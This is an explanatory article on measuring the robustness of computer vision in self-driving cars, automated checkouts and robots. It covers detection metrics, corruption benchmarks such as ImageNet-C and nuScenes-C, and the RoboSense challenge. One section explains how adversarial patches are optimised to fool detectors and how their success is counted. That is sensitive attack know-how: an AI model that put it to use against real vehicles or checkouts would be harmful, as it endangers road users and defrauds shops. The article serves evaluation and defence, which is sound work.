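# Testing the robustness of computer vision in self-driving cars, automated checkouts and interactive robots

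## What a robustness test of a vision system measures

Robustness testing in computer vision measures how well a machine keeps recognising things when its camera images differ from the ones its builders trained and tested it on. Self-driving cars, automated shop checkouts and robots that work among people all have a perception system, which turns data from cameras or other sensors into statements about the world ("stop sign, 30 metres ahead"). The machines act on those statements, usually before any person has checked them.

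*A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) cites ISO's broad definition of robustness as the degree to which an AI system maintains its performance "under any circumstances". No test can cover every circumstance, so each test covers a few. These include natural disturbances, such as fog, glare, clutter or a camera that has slipped out of position, and adversarial attacks, which are changes someone designed to make the system err. Wang and colleagues also observe that researchers mostly assess the model, meaning the neural network on its own, and not the system around it. A published robustness figure therefore usually describes how a network performed on a set of images and doesn't show whether a car would have braked.

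### From one image to a list of objects

Many perception systems rely on an object detector, a neural network that finds objects in an image and names them. For example, a car's front camera might capture a frame showing a stop sign and two parked cars. The network receives the frame as a grid of pixel values and proposes candidate objects. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, define each candidate as a box (the position, width and height of a rectangle in the image), a class from a list the builders fixed in advance, and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

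The detector may at first propose six boxes for the sign, each a few pixels from the next. Most detectors then use non-maximum suppression, which keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes the others that overlap it heavily. Some recent detectors don't need this step. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of real-time detectors that are trained to output one box per object directly, taking 1.7 to 11.8 milliseconds per image depending on the size of the model.

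The software then discards every box whose score falls below a fixed threshold and outputs the rest. *Beyond the Survey* (2026), a comparison of programs that follow objects from frame to frame, found that thresholds between 0.5 and 0.7 gave the best trade-off. If the car's threshold is 0.6, and a stop sign scores 0.91 on a clear day and 0.55 in haze, the software won't report the sign to the rest of the car in haze, even though the network found it and put the box in the right place. *Learned Non-Maximum Suppression for 3D Object Detection* (2026) criticises fixed rules because they ignore crowding and partly hidden objects, and often delete valid detections.

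### Scoring the boxes

To grade a detector, an evaluator needs a rule for when a box counts as right. The usual one is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|B_p \cap B_g|}{|B_p \cup B_g|}$$

Here $B_p$ is the predicted box and $B_g$ the reference box. Suppose the sign fills a square of 100 by 100 pixels and the detector draws a same-sized square 20 pixels too far to the right. The two share 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. The detection counts as correct if the evaluator requires an IoU of 0.5, but not if the requirement is 0.7. Under the counting rules in *Zephyron* (2026), a design for a solar-assisted mobile robot, a real object can account for at most one correct detection, a leftover box is a false positive, and a leftover object is a miss.

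Those counts give precision, the share of the boxes that are right, and recall, the share of the real objects that the detector found. Both depend on the score threshold, and raising it generally trades recall for precision. Average precision (AP) gets round this by running through all the thresholds. The evaluator ranks the boxes of one class by score, admits them one at a time and recomputes both numbers at each step. With four stop signs in the test images and five boxes from the detector, the result might be:

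| Score of the box | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.30 | no | 0.60 | 0.75 |

AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall, after smoothing that gives each recall level the highest precision reached at that level or any higher one. In the example, precision is 1.00 over the first half of the recall range and 0.75 over the next quarter. The last quarter adds nothing because the detector never found the fourth sign. The area is 0.5 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69.

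Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of this figure over all classes. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) distinguishes two common versions. mAP@50 requires an IoU of at least 0.5, while mAP@50:95 averages the results for ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, uses the second, stricter version. *Probabilistic Object Detection* (2018) describes COCO's procedure in detail, including the 101 recall levels at which it samples the curve. The YOLO26 detectors score 40.9 to 57.5 out of 100 on COCO.

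mAP can miss a loss of robustness because AP depends on the order of the detector's scores and hardly at all on their size. Suppose fog halves every score in the table. The order stays the same, so the AP stays at 0.69. But a car with its threshold at 0.6, which reported three of the four signs in the clear images, now reports none. A metric computed at one fixed threshold would show this failure. At 0.6, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall as 2PR/(P + R), is 0.75 for the clear images and, counted directly from the hits and misses, zero for the foggy ones. *Beyond the Survey* prefers such fixed-threshold metrics for comparing detectors inside tracking programs, for essentially this reason.

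### Natural disturbances and the corruption error

In *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision*, Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021) sort disturbances such as fog by where they enter the image. Weather, lighting and objects blocking the view belong to the environment. Noise, lens distortion and the camera's position belong to the sensor, and compression comes later, when software processes the picture. They treat the affected images as rare samples from the ordinary world, so standard test sets reveal little about how a model handles them. If one frame in a thousand shows snow, a model can fail on every snowy frame and its average accuracy will barely drop. Drenkow and colleagues report that in studies comparing clean and degraded images, accuracy often fell by as much as 30 to 40 per cent on the degraded ones.

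The benchmark that gave this kind of testing its usual form is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It tests classifiers, networks that give one label to a whole image and draw no boxes. Software applies 15 corruptions to the photographs, among them fog, snow, motion blur and sensor noise, each at five levels of severity. Because some corruptions are simply harder than others, the benchmark divides a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an early image network that serves as a yardstick. For a network $f$ and a corruption $c$, the corruption error is

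$$CE_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

where $E_{s,c}$ is the share of images that a network labels wrongly at severity $s$. For ResNet-50, a later and much better network, the corruption error in fog was 66 per cent. If AlexNet's five error rates in fog had added up to 350 percentage points, those of ResNet-50 would have added up to 231. Averaged over all 15 corruptions, the value was 76.7 per cent.

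That is a gain in robustness in one sense, but ResNet-50 also made far fewer errors than AlexNet on clean photographs, 23.9 per cent against 43.5. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore computed a relative measure by subtracting each network's clean error before dividing. ResNet-50 scored 105 per cent, meaning that the corruptions reduced its accuracy slightly more than they reduced AlexNet's. It made fewer errors in fog because it was more accurate in general. A person about to cross the road in front of the car cares about the total number of errors in fog, while an engineer who wants to know whether a new design has made the network less sensitive to fog needs the relative measure.

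These networks are old, and their results are now of historical interest. The method also has limits that better networks do not remove. The average gives elastic stretching of the image the same weight as snow, regardless of how likely a given camera is to encounter either, and the fog is computer-generated.

### Attacks, patches and how to count their successes

Corruption tests measure a model's average performance under disturbances chosen without reference to that model, while adversarial attacks search for the worst case. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes adversarial examples as modified inputs that stay similar to the original but change the model's prediction to suit the attacker. In the classic version, the attacker changes many pixels by amounts too small to see, which requires access to the image data after the camera has recorded it.

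A patch needs no such access. Brown and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, gave up on invisibility and computed a conspicuous pattern that anyone could print and put down in front of a camera. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Bias-based Universal Adversarial Patch Attack for Automatic Check-out*, write the operation as

$$x' = (1 - M) \odot x + M \odot \delta$$

The original image is $x$, the patch is $\delta$, and $x'$ is the image that the model receives. The mask $M$ is the same size as the image, with a 1 at every pixel that the patch replaces and a 0 at every pixel that stays the same. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. In the digital experiments, the patch measured 32 by 32 pixels in an image of 512 by 512, about 0.4 per cent of the area.

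The equation describes pasting in software, where the patch arrives exactly as its designer computed it. A printed patch never does. The camera records it from some angle and distance, in some light, with the printer's colours. A pattern that works for only one arrangement of pixels would fail at the next step the camera took. Designers therefore seek a patch that works on average, and *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) states the aim, in essence, as

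$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\left[\log \Pr\left(y^{*} \mid A(\delta, x, l, t)\right)\right]$$

The function $A$ transforms the patch by $t$ (a rotation or a change of size or brightness) and pastes it into image $x$ at location $l$. The label that the attacker wants is $y^{*}$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images, transformations and locations.

An attack's score is its attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. What counts as success depends on the aim. A hiding attack succeeds when the detector misses the object, an appearing attack when it reports an object that does not exist, and an altering attack when it mistakes one object for another. Suppose an evaluator takes 200 pictures of a stop sign with a patch on it and the detector misses the sign in 90 of them, a success rate of 45 per cent. Suppose also that the detector misses the sign without the patch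 in 30 of 200 pictures taken from the same positions, or 15 per cent, because some are dark or taken from far away. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) subtract this baseline from the success rate and call the result the attack gain, here 45 − 15 = 30 percentage points.

Even the gain can flatter the attacker, since any sticker hides part of the sign. This is the reason for a control patch, a harmless sticker of the same size in the same place. If the detector misses the sign in 50 of 200 pictures with a plain sticker on it, covering the sign accounts for 10 of the 30 points and the pattern for the other 20. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022) makes a comparison of this sort, with random patches alongside adversarial ones. Yuan and Zhang's baseline has no sticker at all, and their default patch takes up 20 per cent of the target, so their gain mixes the two effects. (For an attack that aims at one particular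 wrong label this matters less, because a blank sticker will seldom produce that label by luck.)

In the paper's physical experiment, researchers attached printed patches to seven objects, three of them road signs, took about 305 photographs of each from varying positions, and gave the photographs to an image classifier. From less than a metre away and almost head-on, the attack succeeded in 62.57 per cent of the pictures. From the same distance but more than 45 degrees to the side, it succeeded in 0.19 per cent. A steep angle alone does not defeat the patches, however, because at equally steep angles between one and three metres away, the rate was 66.89 per cent. The overall rate of 45.26 per cent is therefore a poor guide to the rate at any one of these positions. A common shortcut is to use software to warp a flat picture of the patch and paste it onto an image of the scene, in this case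 a computer rendering reconstructed from photographs. This method predicted 59.85 per cent success for the close, steep views where the real patches almost never worked.

Success rates also depend on what the attacker knows. NIST defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and model architecture. NIST acknowledges that this is a very strong assumption but defends it as a way to test against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works internally and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) adds the transfer attack, in which the attacker computes the pattern on one model and uses it against another. Someone with a printer but no access to a car's software would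 have to rely on something like a transfer attack, so a high white-box success rate is weak evidence about their chances. A low white-box rate is also weak evidence of safety if the evaluator used a poor attack.

### The three systems

A self-driving car's cameras record the road, other vehicles, people and signs, often together with lidar, a sensor that measures distance by laser. Driving requires knowing where objects are in space, so a typical 3D detector gives each object a position, dimensions, a heading, a class, a confidence score and a velocity. Planning software uses this list of objects to choose a path, and the controls steer and brake. Evaluators often compute the overlap between predicted and actual boxes on the ground plane, as if from above, because vehicles collide there. The car sees the same sign in many frames as it approaches, so some studies of traffic signs also score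 the whole system's response to a sign.

Cameras at an automated checkout record a customer's shopping. Liu and colleagues describe the output as a tally of products, which billing software then uses. An item's position in the image doesn't matter once the system has counted it, so researchers score the complete shopping list. Items appear from different sides and under different lighting. Many already carry price tags and stickers, so an adversarial patch would not stand out.

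A robot's cameras record a workspace such as a table, often with people's hands in it. Gammelli and colleagues explain that when an arm plans its own grasps, the perception system has to supply a cup's exact position, orientation and size. A planner then turns these into a movement. Some newer robots use a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes the images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs the movements directly. Such a model doesn't have to produce boxes, so IoU and mAP may not apply, and evaluators count how often the robot completes its task. The arm's movement also changes what the camera records next. In a closed-loop test, which includes this feedback, a small early error can grow, but the robot can also detect that the cup has moved and try again.

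## Why the setting determines the test

Someone deciding whether to put a network in a car, a shop or a robot needs to know how often the machine will go wrong there and how much harm it will do. Settings differ in which disturbances occur, what an attacker can reach and gain, how single errors combine into an outcome, and how serious that outcome is. A general robustness score does not account for these differences, so it cannot replace a test of the specific deployment.

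### The argument, premise by premise

Snow is routine for a car in northern Norway. It is rare in Egypt or Florida, an example from Drenkow and colleagues, and doesn't occur at an indoor checkout. They call robustness a relative measure because any figure depends on which alteration the evaluator chose and how they measured its effect. Of 53 studies they reviewed, 38 tested image classification and only four tested object detection. Far more focused on sensor effects such as noise (25) than on the environment (9).

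Attackers also differ from one setting to another. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue that a security test should start from what a realistic attacker wants, knows and can do. They examined more than fifty papers on defences, and in nearly all of them the attacker was given a random image and could make only small changes to it. They could not find a real product whose attacker would need the change to be invisible. Someone who wants cars to drive through a junction without stopping can put a bag over the stop sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle.

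The settings differ in whether the attacker can choose the object. Someone tampering with a stop sign has to use the sign already at the junction. A shopper chooses which products to buy and how to lay them on the counter, and a visitor to a kitchen where a robot works can bring in almost anything. A test that always adds a sticker to a given object therefore suits self-driving cars much better than automated checkouts or interactive robots.

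Not every error helps the attacker. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of attack research, gives the example of an intruder at a door with face recognition, who gains nothing if the system mistakes them for someone else without access. In a shop, suppose a patch on a bottle of wine makes the automated checkout misidentify it in 60 of 100 attempts, but as a cheaper product in only 6. The attack success rate is 60 per cent if any misidentification counts and 6 per cent if the thief has to save money.

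The third premise is that errors add up differently in different settings. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) defines failure over a whole simulated run and estimates how likely the run is to fall below a safety threshold. A car may behave no differently if its detector misses the vehicle ahead in one frame, but it may crash if the detector misses that vehicle in every frame for two seconds. At an automated checkout, a single missed item makes the bill wrong.

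A wrong bill at an automated checkout might cost the shop a few euros, while a self-driving car that fails to detect a pedestrian can kill someone. Even within one setting, driving past a real stop sign has different consequences from braking for one that isn't there.

All of this fits into one expression for the average cost of using a system in a particular setting:

$$R = \sum_{c} p(c) \sum_{o} P(o \mid c)\, L(o)$$

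Here $p(c)$ is how often condition $c$ occurs, $P(o \mid c)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ in that condition, and $L(o)$ is the loss that outcome causes. A benchmark such as ImageNet-C weights conditions equally rather than by $p(c)$, and it counts wrong labels rather than measuring outcomes and the losses they cause.

The weight a test gives to each kind of disturbance can change which detector scores better. Suppose detector A errs on 10 per cent of foggy images and 30 per cent of cluttered ones, and detector B does the opposite. A benchmark with equal weights gives both an error rate of 20 per cent. On a coast road where nine in ten disturbed images are foggy and the rest are cluttered, A errs on 12 per cent of them and B on 28 per cent. In a shop with plenty of clutter and no fog, A errs on 30 per cent and B on 10 per cent. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through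 Robustness Evaluation* (2021) proposes using realistic weights from the start by combining robustness results with an operational profile, a description of how people will use the software.

Frequency is a less useful guide for attacks, because people who discover that a trick works will use it more often. Evaluators can instead look for the worst attack that a plausible attacker could carry out, but who counts as plausible depends on the setting.

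### One detector in three jobs

Suppose a detector is right 95 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, meaning that one error does not change the chance of the next.

Suppose a vision system at an automated checkout identifies each item correctly 95 per cent of the time. If its errors are independent, it identifies all the items in a basket of 12 correctly with a probability of $0.95^{12}$, so the shop bills about 54 per cent of these baskets correctly.

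Suppose a car's detector looks for a stop sign at five moments on the way to a junction, and the software treats one detection as enough. Each time, the detector has an independent 5 per cent chance of being wrong, whether or not there is a sign. (A real detector may not be wrong equally often in both cases.) It misses a real sign at all five moments with a probability of $0.05^5$, or about 3 times in 10 million, but where there is no sign, it reports at least one with a probability of $1 - 0.95^5$, or 23 per cent. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found a similar rule in commercial cars, which keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it. If the software instead required a detection at three or more of the five moments, both errors would occur in about 0.12 per cent of cases, although the detector and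 its benchmark score would be unchanged.

A robot that makes each decision correctly 95 per cent of the time, and needs 20 correct decisions in a row to clear a table, succeeds 36 per cent of the time, since $0.95^{20} = 0.36$. If it can notice each mistake and try again once, a decision fails only when both attempts do, which happens 0.25 per cent of the time. The robot then clears the table 95 per cent of the time.

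Real errors are seldom independent. Low sun that hides a sign will probably still hide it half a second later, and a bottle with an unfamiliar label will still be unfamiliar on the second look. In a simple model, one journey, basket or task in ten takes place in hard conditions, where the detector errs 41 per cent of the time, and it errs 1 per cent of the time in the rest. Its average accuracy is still 95 per cent. When errors are completely dependent, the detector is either right or wrong for a whole run, so a second attempt gives the same result as the first.

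| Outcome | Independent errors | One run in ten is hard | All right or all wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct bill for 12 items | 54% | 80% | 95% |
| Real sign missed at all five moments | 0.00003% | 0.12% | 5% |
| False sign at one or more of five moments | 23% | 14% | 5% |
| Robot completes 20 decisions | 36% | 74% | 95% |
| Robot completes them with one retry each | 95% | 90% | 95% |

Correlation between errors helps the checkout by concentrating them in fewer baskets, and it also reduces false signs. But it makes a completely missed sign about 3,700 times as likely in the middle column as in the first, and the benefit of a retry falls from 59 percentage points to 16 and then to zero. An evaluator who multiplies single-image error rates together will overestimate how many baskets contain errors and greatly underestimate the chance of missing a stop sign.

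*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports that when several extreme conditions were combined, the average confidence of a group of models in a stop sign rose and fell erratically, and detection remained unreliable as the car came closer. Test images drawn at random from thousands of journeys can't reveal this pattern, even if they give the average error rate exactly. The evaluator needs repeated images of the same sign in the same bad conditions.

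### Driving, checkouts and robots compared

The table gives typical cases. A delivery van in a closed depot or a robot behind a safety fence would need different entries.

| | Driving | Automated checkout | Robot among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common disturbances | Weather, glare, darkness, dirty or shifted sensors | Items hiding one another, hands, new packaging, shop lighting | Clutter, people moving about, rearranged rooms, the robot's own motion |
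| Attacker's access | Signs, road surface, roadside; seldom the software | The products themselves, before and during the scan | Objects in the workspace, sometimes the instructions |
| Attacker's motive | Disruption or harm | A lower bill | Disruption, damage or harm |
| Unit of failure | One encounter, such as an approach to a junction | One complete shopping list | One complete task |
| Chance of correction | Later frames, other sensors, a driver if there is one; seconds at most | Customer or staff, or a later stock count | Another attempt, unless something has broken or someone is hurt |
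| Cost of failure | Injury or death; needless braking | Lost revenue, overcharged customers, delay | A failed task, a broken object, an injury |

Robustness tests usually give too little weight to whether errors can be corrected. Customers at an automated checkout have good reason to report an item that was billed twice, but much less reason to report one that is missing from the bill. A test that treats the two errors alike will overestimate how well customers protect the shop. When a robot tries to grasp a cup, a second attempt is very useful if the first missed the cup, but useless if it knocked the cup off the table.

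### What general benchmarks are good for

General benchmarks are still useful. A laboratory can run one on a new network without owning a car, a shop or a robot, and the results are comparable because everyone uses the same images. Benchmarks also reveal weaknesses that many systems share, which anyone building a camera system would want to know about. Of the 31 studies in Drenkow and colleagues' review that compared several kinds of corruption, 20 found that noise did the most damage and five found that blur did.

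Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022) give a stronger argument for general tests in *A.I. Robustness*, a survey of 380 papers. They cite work that found a close correlation between accuracy on ordinary data and accuracy on shifted data across a wide range of models and shifts. Where that correlation holds, a general test that is easy to run will pick out many of the better models. They also want evaluations that don't depend on a particular model or disturbance, to give the field a common baseline. But they call for domain-specific disturbances as well, and concede that no list of these can be complete. Tests for one setting are therefore limited too, because their designers have to guess what will go wrong, and a general collection of corruptions may include something they missed.

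But the correlation does not always hold. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) tested models with ImageNet accuracies between 57 and 83 per cent on six practical tasks, including classifying images from wildlife cameras and satellites. On several tasks, models with higher ImageNet accuracy were not consistently better. On some, altering the training images helped even where a better network design did not. The study measured ordinary accuracy, so it bears on robustness only indirectly, but it suggests that a general score is better suited to shortlisting systems than to approving them.

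### The RoboSense challenge

A 2025 competition tested more directly how far results carry over. *The RoboSense Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports on its five contests in robot perception, which drew 143 teams from 85 institutions. In one contest, teams started with labelled lidar scans from cars and had to detect objects in unlabelled scans from drones and then from four-legged robots. The results show what happens when the machine carrying the sensor changes. They are little help in judging the effects of fog or glare, because lidar does not respond to these as a camera does.

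The contest used a dataset from *Perspective-Invariant 3D Object Detection* (2025), which measured how cars, drones and legged robots differ. A car's sensor tilts by less than 5 degrees as the car drives, while sensors on drones and legged robots tilt by up to 20 degrees. Most of what a lidar sensor records is slightly below it on a car, far below it on a drone, and above it on a legged robot.

The same study trained 18 existing detectors on car data and tested each on cars, legged robots and drones, requiring an IoU of 0.7. PV-RCNN++ was the best on cars, with an average precision of 57.01, but scored only 22.35 on legged robots. IA-SSD came sixteenth on cars with 34.91 and first on legged robots with 24.89. Its lead over PV-RCNN++ on legged robots is only about 2.5 points, but PV-RCNN++ losing the 22-point lead it had on cars matters more. On drones, PV-RCNN++ still outscored IA-SSD, 40.10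 to 35.79.

Randomly tilting the car scans during training had an even more uneven effect. PV-RCNN++ lost 0.41 points on cars but gained 8.74 on legged robots and 7.82 on drones. An engineer who tested only on a car benchmark would have seen a slight loss and probably discarded the change.

In the challenge, the teams could adapt their methods to each new machine but had no labels for it. The scores below are average precision for detecting cars, at an IoU of 0.5. The organisers' baseline combined an older detector with a standard adaptation method.

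| Team | From a drone | From a legged robot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visionary | 66.94 | 64.17 | −2.77 |
| DUTLu_group | 62.67 | 58.76 | −3.91 |
| Point Loom | 62.25 | 56.30 | −5.95 |
| TeamArcN | 57.60 | 36.59 | −21.01 |
| Organisers' baseline | 45.07 | 28.53 | −16.54 |

The teams rank in the same order in both columns, which is a point in favour of general tests. The drone results would have been a good guide to which team's approach to prefer for a legged robot, but not to whether that approach was good enough, since TeamArcN trailed Visionary by 9 points on drones and by almost 28 on legged robots. Some teams also changed their detector or its settings between the two rounds, so the table compares approaches rather than fixed models across machines.

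The approaches that carried over best dealt with the physical difference between the machines. Visionary's software estimated where the ground was in each scan and rotated the scan to level it, which added 5.09 points. The team had also trained its detector on six large lidar datasets beforehand. DUTLu_group tilted its training scans at random, which added 14.5 points on cars. Then it retrained the detector on the detector's most confident predictions for the new machine, which added another 11.0. TeamArcN tried to make the network's internal features similar across all machines. It built on IA-SSD, the detector that had ranked first on legged robots in the earlier comparison, so even a ranking from the right setting did not predict how a finished system would do. There were too few teams, with too many differences between them, to determine why some approaches carried over better.

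The ranking for legged robots changes if only the detection of people counts. The final ranking averaged the scores for cars and pedestrians, and Visionary won with 58.54. For pedestrians alone, a team called Hunter scored 55.07 and Visionary 52.92, while DUTLu_group dropped to fifth with 49.81. A robot that works indoors meets many people and no cars, so its builders might reasonably prefer Hunter's system, although a two-point lead in one contest is weak evidence.

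A much smaller change of setting can also matter. In a contest that used simulated driving data, the task stayed the same but the lidar sat in different places on the car. Point Loom reported that moving the sensors cut the baseline's mAP from 87.9 to 63.0 and its own system's from 90.4 to 74.6. The gap between the two systems grew from 2.5 points to 11.6, so testing only the usual sensor positions would have hidden most of the better system's advantage.

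The right measure of accuracy also depends on whether someone can correct the system's mistakes before it acts. In a contest where software had to find an aerial image that matched a written description, the winning team's system ranked the right image first in 38.31 per cent of cases and among the top ten in 61.32 per cent. The runner-up's figures were 28.34 and 66.11 per cent. The winner's system would be better for a drone that acts on the first result, but the runner-up's would be better for an operator who looks through ten candidates before sending the drone.

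The contest closest to robots among people took place in simulated homes, offices and shops with up to six moving people. Kong and colleagues ranked the systems by

$$\text{Total} = 0.4 \cdot \text{SR} + 0.3 \cdot \text{SPL} + 0.3 \cdot \text{PSC}$$

SR is the share of runs in which the robot reached its goal, SPL reduces that share for detours, and PSC is the share of time steps in which the robot stayed at least half a metre from everyone. The organisers also recorded the share of runs in which the robot hit a person, but the formula leaves collisions out. The winning robot kept its distance in 86.3 per cent of time steps but hit someone in 32.4 per cent of runs. The team with the fewest collisions, at 30.8 per cent, came seventh. Collisions could not serve as the only measure either, because the robot with the lowest collision rate in the first round reached its goal in just 19 per cent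 of runs.

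## Weather, lighting and sensor faults in driving

Cars drive in rain, fog and low sun, and their sensors get dirty, slip out of position and sometimes fail. Bad weather and faults are rare, so recording and labelling enough examples is slow and expensive. Most researchers therefore start with recordings from ordinary conditions, use software to corrupt the sensor data, and measure how much accuracy a detector loses.

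### Turning recordings into a robustness test

Much of this work uses two public datasets, KITTI and nuScenes. KITTI has images from a front camera and matching lidar scans, mostly in clear weather. nuScenes has 1,000 sequences of about 20 seconds each, recorded with a lidar and six cameras covering all sides of the car, with labelled boxes around objects every half second. *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) adds common corruptions to both datasets to create KITTI-C and nuScenes-C.

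The researchers chose 27 disturbances and wrote software that applies each one at five levels of severity. They ran it on the validation recordings, which the detectors had not trained on, and kept the original labelled boxes. Adding fog with software doesn't move a parked car, so nobody has to label the scene again. The same detector then processes the clean and damaged copies. Any difference in its score comes from the disturbance, since the streets, traffic and sensors are identical.

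Keeping the labels causes a problem for two of the lidar disturbances, which delete points. They sometimes delete every point on a car, and the benchmark still counts that car as missed. The team considered dropping such objects but kept them because a detector with a working camera could still find them.

### What the disturbances do to camera and lidar data

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving*, divide natural disturbances into environment noise, sensor noise and object noise. The first two are much the same as in Drenkow and colleagues' scheme. Object noise comes from an object's unusual shape, state or viewing angle. The paper lists motion blur under object noise but also uses it to illustrate sensor noise. Either can be right, depending on whether the object or the camera was moving.

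| Disturbance | Camera image | Lidar scan |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, snow | Streaks or flakes cover objects | Drops and flakes weaken real echoes and add false ones |
| Fog | Contrast drops, most of all for distant objects | Distant objects vanish and points appear in empty air |
| Low sun | Glare hides part of the picture | Distances become unreliable in the direction of the sun |
| Motion | Objects or the whole picture smear | Points from a single scan no longer fit together |
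| Failed sensor | One or more views go black or freeze | Part or all of the scan is missing |
| Misalignment | Pixels match the wrong lidar points | Points match the wrong pixels |

Fog shows how differently the two sensors suffer. A lidar pulse has to cross the fog twice, so the share of its echo that survives from an object at distance $R$ is

$$e^{-2\alpha R}$$

where $\alpha$ describes the thickness of the fog. In the thickest fog in KITTI-C, $\alpha$ is 0.06 per metre, and a car 30 metres away returns under 3 per cent of its clear-weather echo. The droplets also reflect some light, which the lidar can mistake for an object. Dong and colleagues' software models this physics for the lidar. For the camera, it adds a fog effect and lays a grey layer over the picture. That layer is as thick over a car 5 metres away as over one 80 metres away, which real fog is not.

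A lidar scan is distorted when the car moves during the scan. If the lidar makes 20 scans per second, a car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour moves 1.4 metres during each one. Software corrects for this using the car's estimated position, and an error in the estimate shifts the scanned points. Bumps can also gradually knock the sensors out of alignment. Dong and colleagues mention a driving dataset whose makers had to recalibrate their sensors almost every day.

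Li and colleagues also built a toolbox that applies 11 of these disturbances to existing camera datasets, each at a random strength. They used it on nuScenes to test two detectors that work from single images. One of them, FCOS3D, had an mAP of 29.8 on clean images, 27.3 in strong sunlight, 18.0 in fog and 2.1 in snow. The toolbox leaves out lidar, failed cameras and misalignment, so it can't test a car that relies on several sensors working together.

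### Measuring the loss

Dong and colleagues average a detector's precision over all disturbances and severities to get $AP_{\text{cor}}$, and then compute the relative corruption error:

$$\mathrm{RCE} = \frac{AP_{\text{clean}} - AP_{\text{cor}}}{AP_{\text{clean}}}$$

BEVFusion, which combines lidar and cameras, fell from 68.45 to an average of 61.03 on nuScenes-C, an RCE of 11 per cent. BEVFormer, which uses only cameras, fell from 41.65 to 22.79, an RCE of 45 per cent. These averages cover different disturbances because detectors without lidar are not tested on lidar faults, so a fair comparison between kinds of sensor has to use the results for a single disturbance.

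RoboBEV, by Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, concentrates on detectors that merge several camera images into a map seen from above. It applies eight disturbances to nuScenes at three severities, including cameras that drop out (two, four or five of the six) and frames that go missing. It scores detectors by NDS, which combines mAP with errors in an object's position, size, heading and speed. One of its measures is the corruption error from ImageNet-C with a detector called DETR3D in place of AlexNet. The other is the resilience rate, the share of the clean score that survives disturbance $i$:

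$$\mathrm{RR}_i = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{3} \mathrm{NDS}_{i,l}}{3 \times \mathrm{NDS}_{\text{clean}}}$$

Among the 30 camera-only systems tested, those that scored higher on clean images generally scored higher on damaged ones too, but they didn't always keep a larger share of their clean score. For example, Sparse4D scored 0.544 on clean images and DETR3D scored 0.422, but in fog both scored about 0.39.

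Other benchmarks took the same approach. *Robo3D* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applies eight disturbances to lidar data alone, and *MultiCorrupt* (2024) corrupts both the lidar and the camera data in nuScenes. The 2024 RoboDrive challenge, a forerunner of RoboSense, turned this kind of testing into a competition. Kong and colleagues call RoboDrive the first large-scale benchmark of driving perception in unfamiliar conditions, though nuScenes-C was already out. They report that the challenge exposed how vulnerable leading models were to common disturbances and sensor failures.

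### Which disturbances do the most damage

The table gives mAP on nuScenes-C. The first three detectors come from Dong and colleagues' study. The last, RoboDistill, is a newer system that Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models*.

| Condition | BEVFormer (cameras) | CenterPoint (lidar) | BEVFusion (both) | RoboDistill (both) |
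|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41.65 | 59.28 | 68.45 | 70.52 |
| Snow | 5.73 | 55.90 | 62.84 | 69.00 |
| Rain | 24.97 | 56.08 | 66.13 | 68.77 |
| Fog | 32.76 | 43.78 | 54.10 | 68.00 |
| Strong sunlight | 41.68 | 54.20 | 64.42 | 68.55 |
| Motion blur | 19.79 | – | 64.74 | 68.91 |
| Fast-moving objects | 20.22 | 44.30 | 51.63 | 58.94 |
| Wrong correction for the car's motion | – | 11.02 | 27.57 | 48.34 |
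| Lidar sees only part of the circle | – | 20.84 | 27.17 | 47.34 |
| Sensors out of line | – | – | 68.39 | 68.21 |
| One sensor's data out of date | – | – | 49.02 | 59.87 |

Snow was the worst problem for the cameras. The worst problems for every system with lidar were a narrowed lidar field of view and a wrong correction for the car's own motion, neither of which is related to weather.

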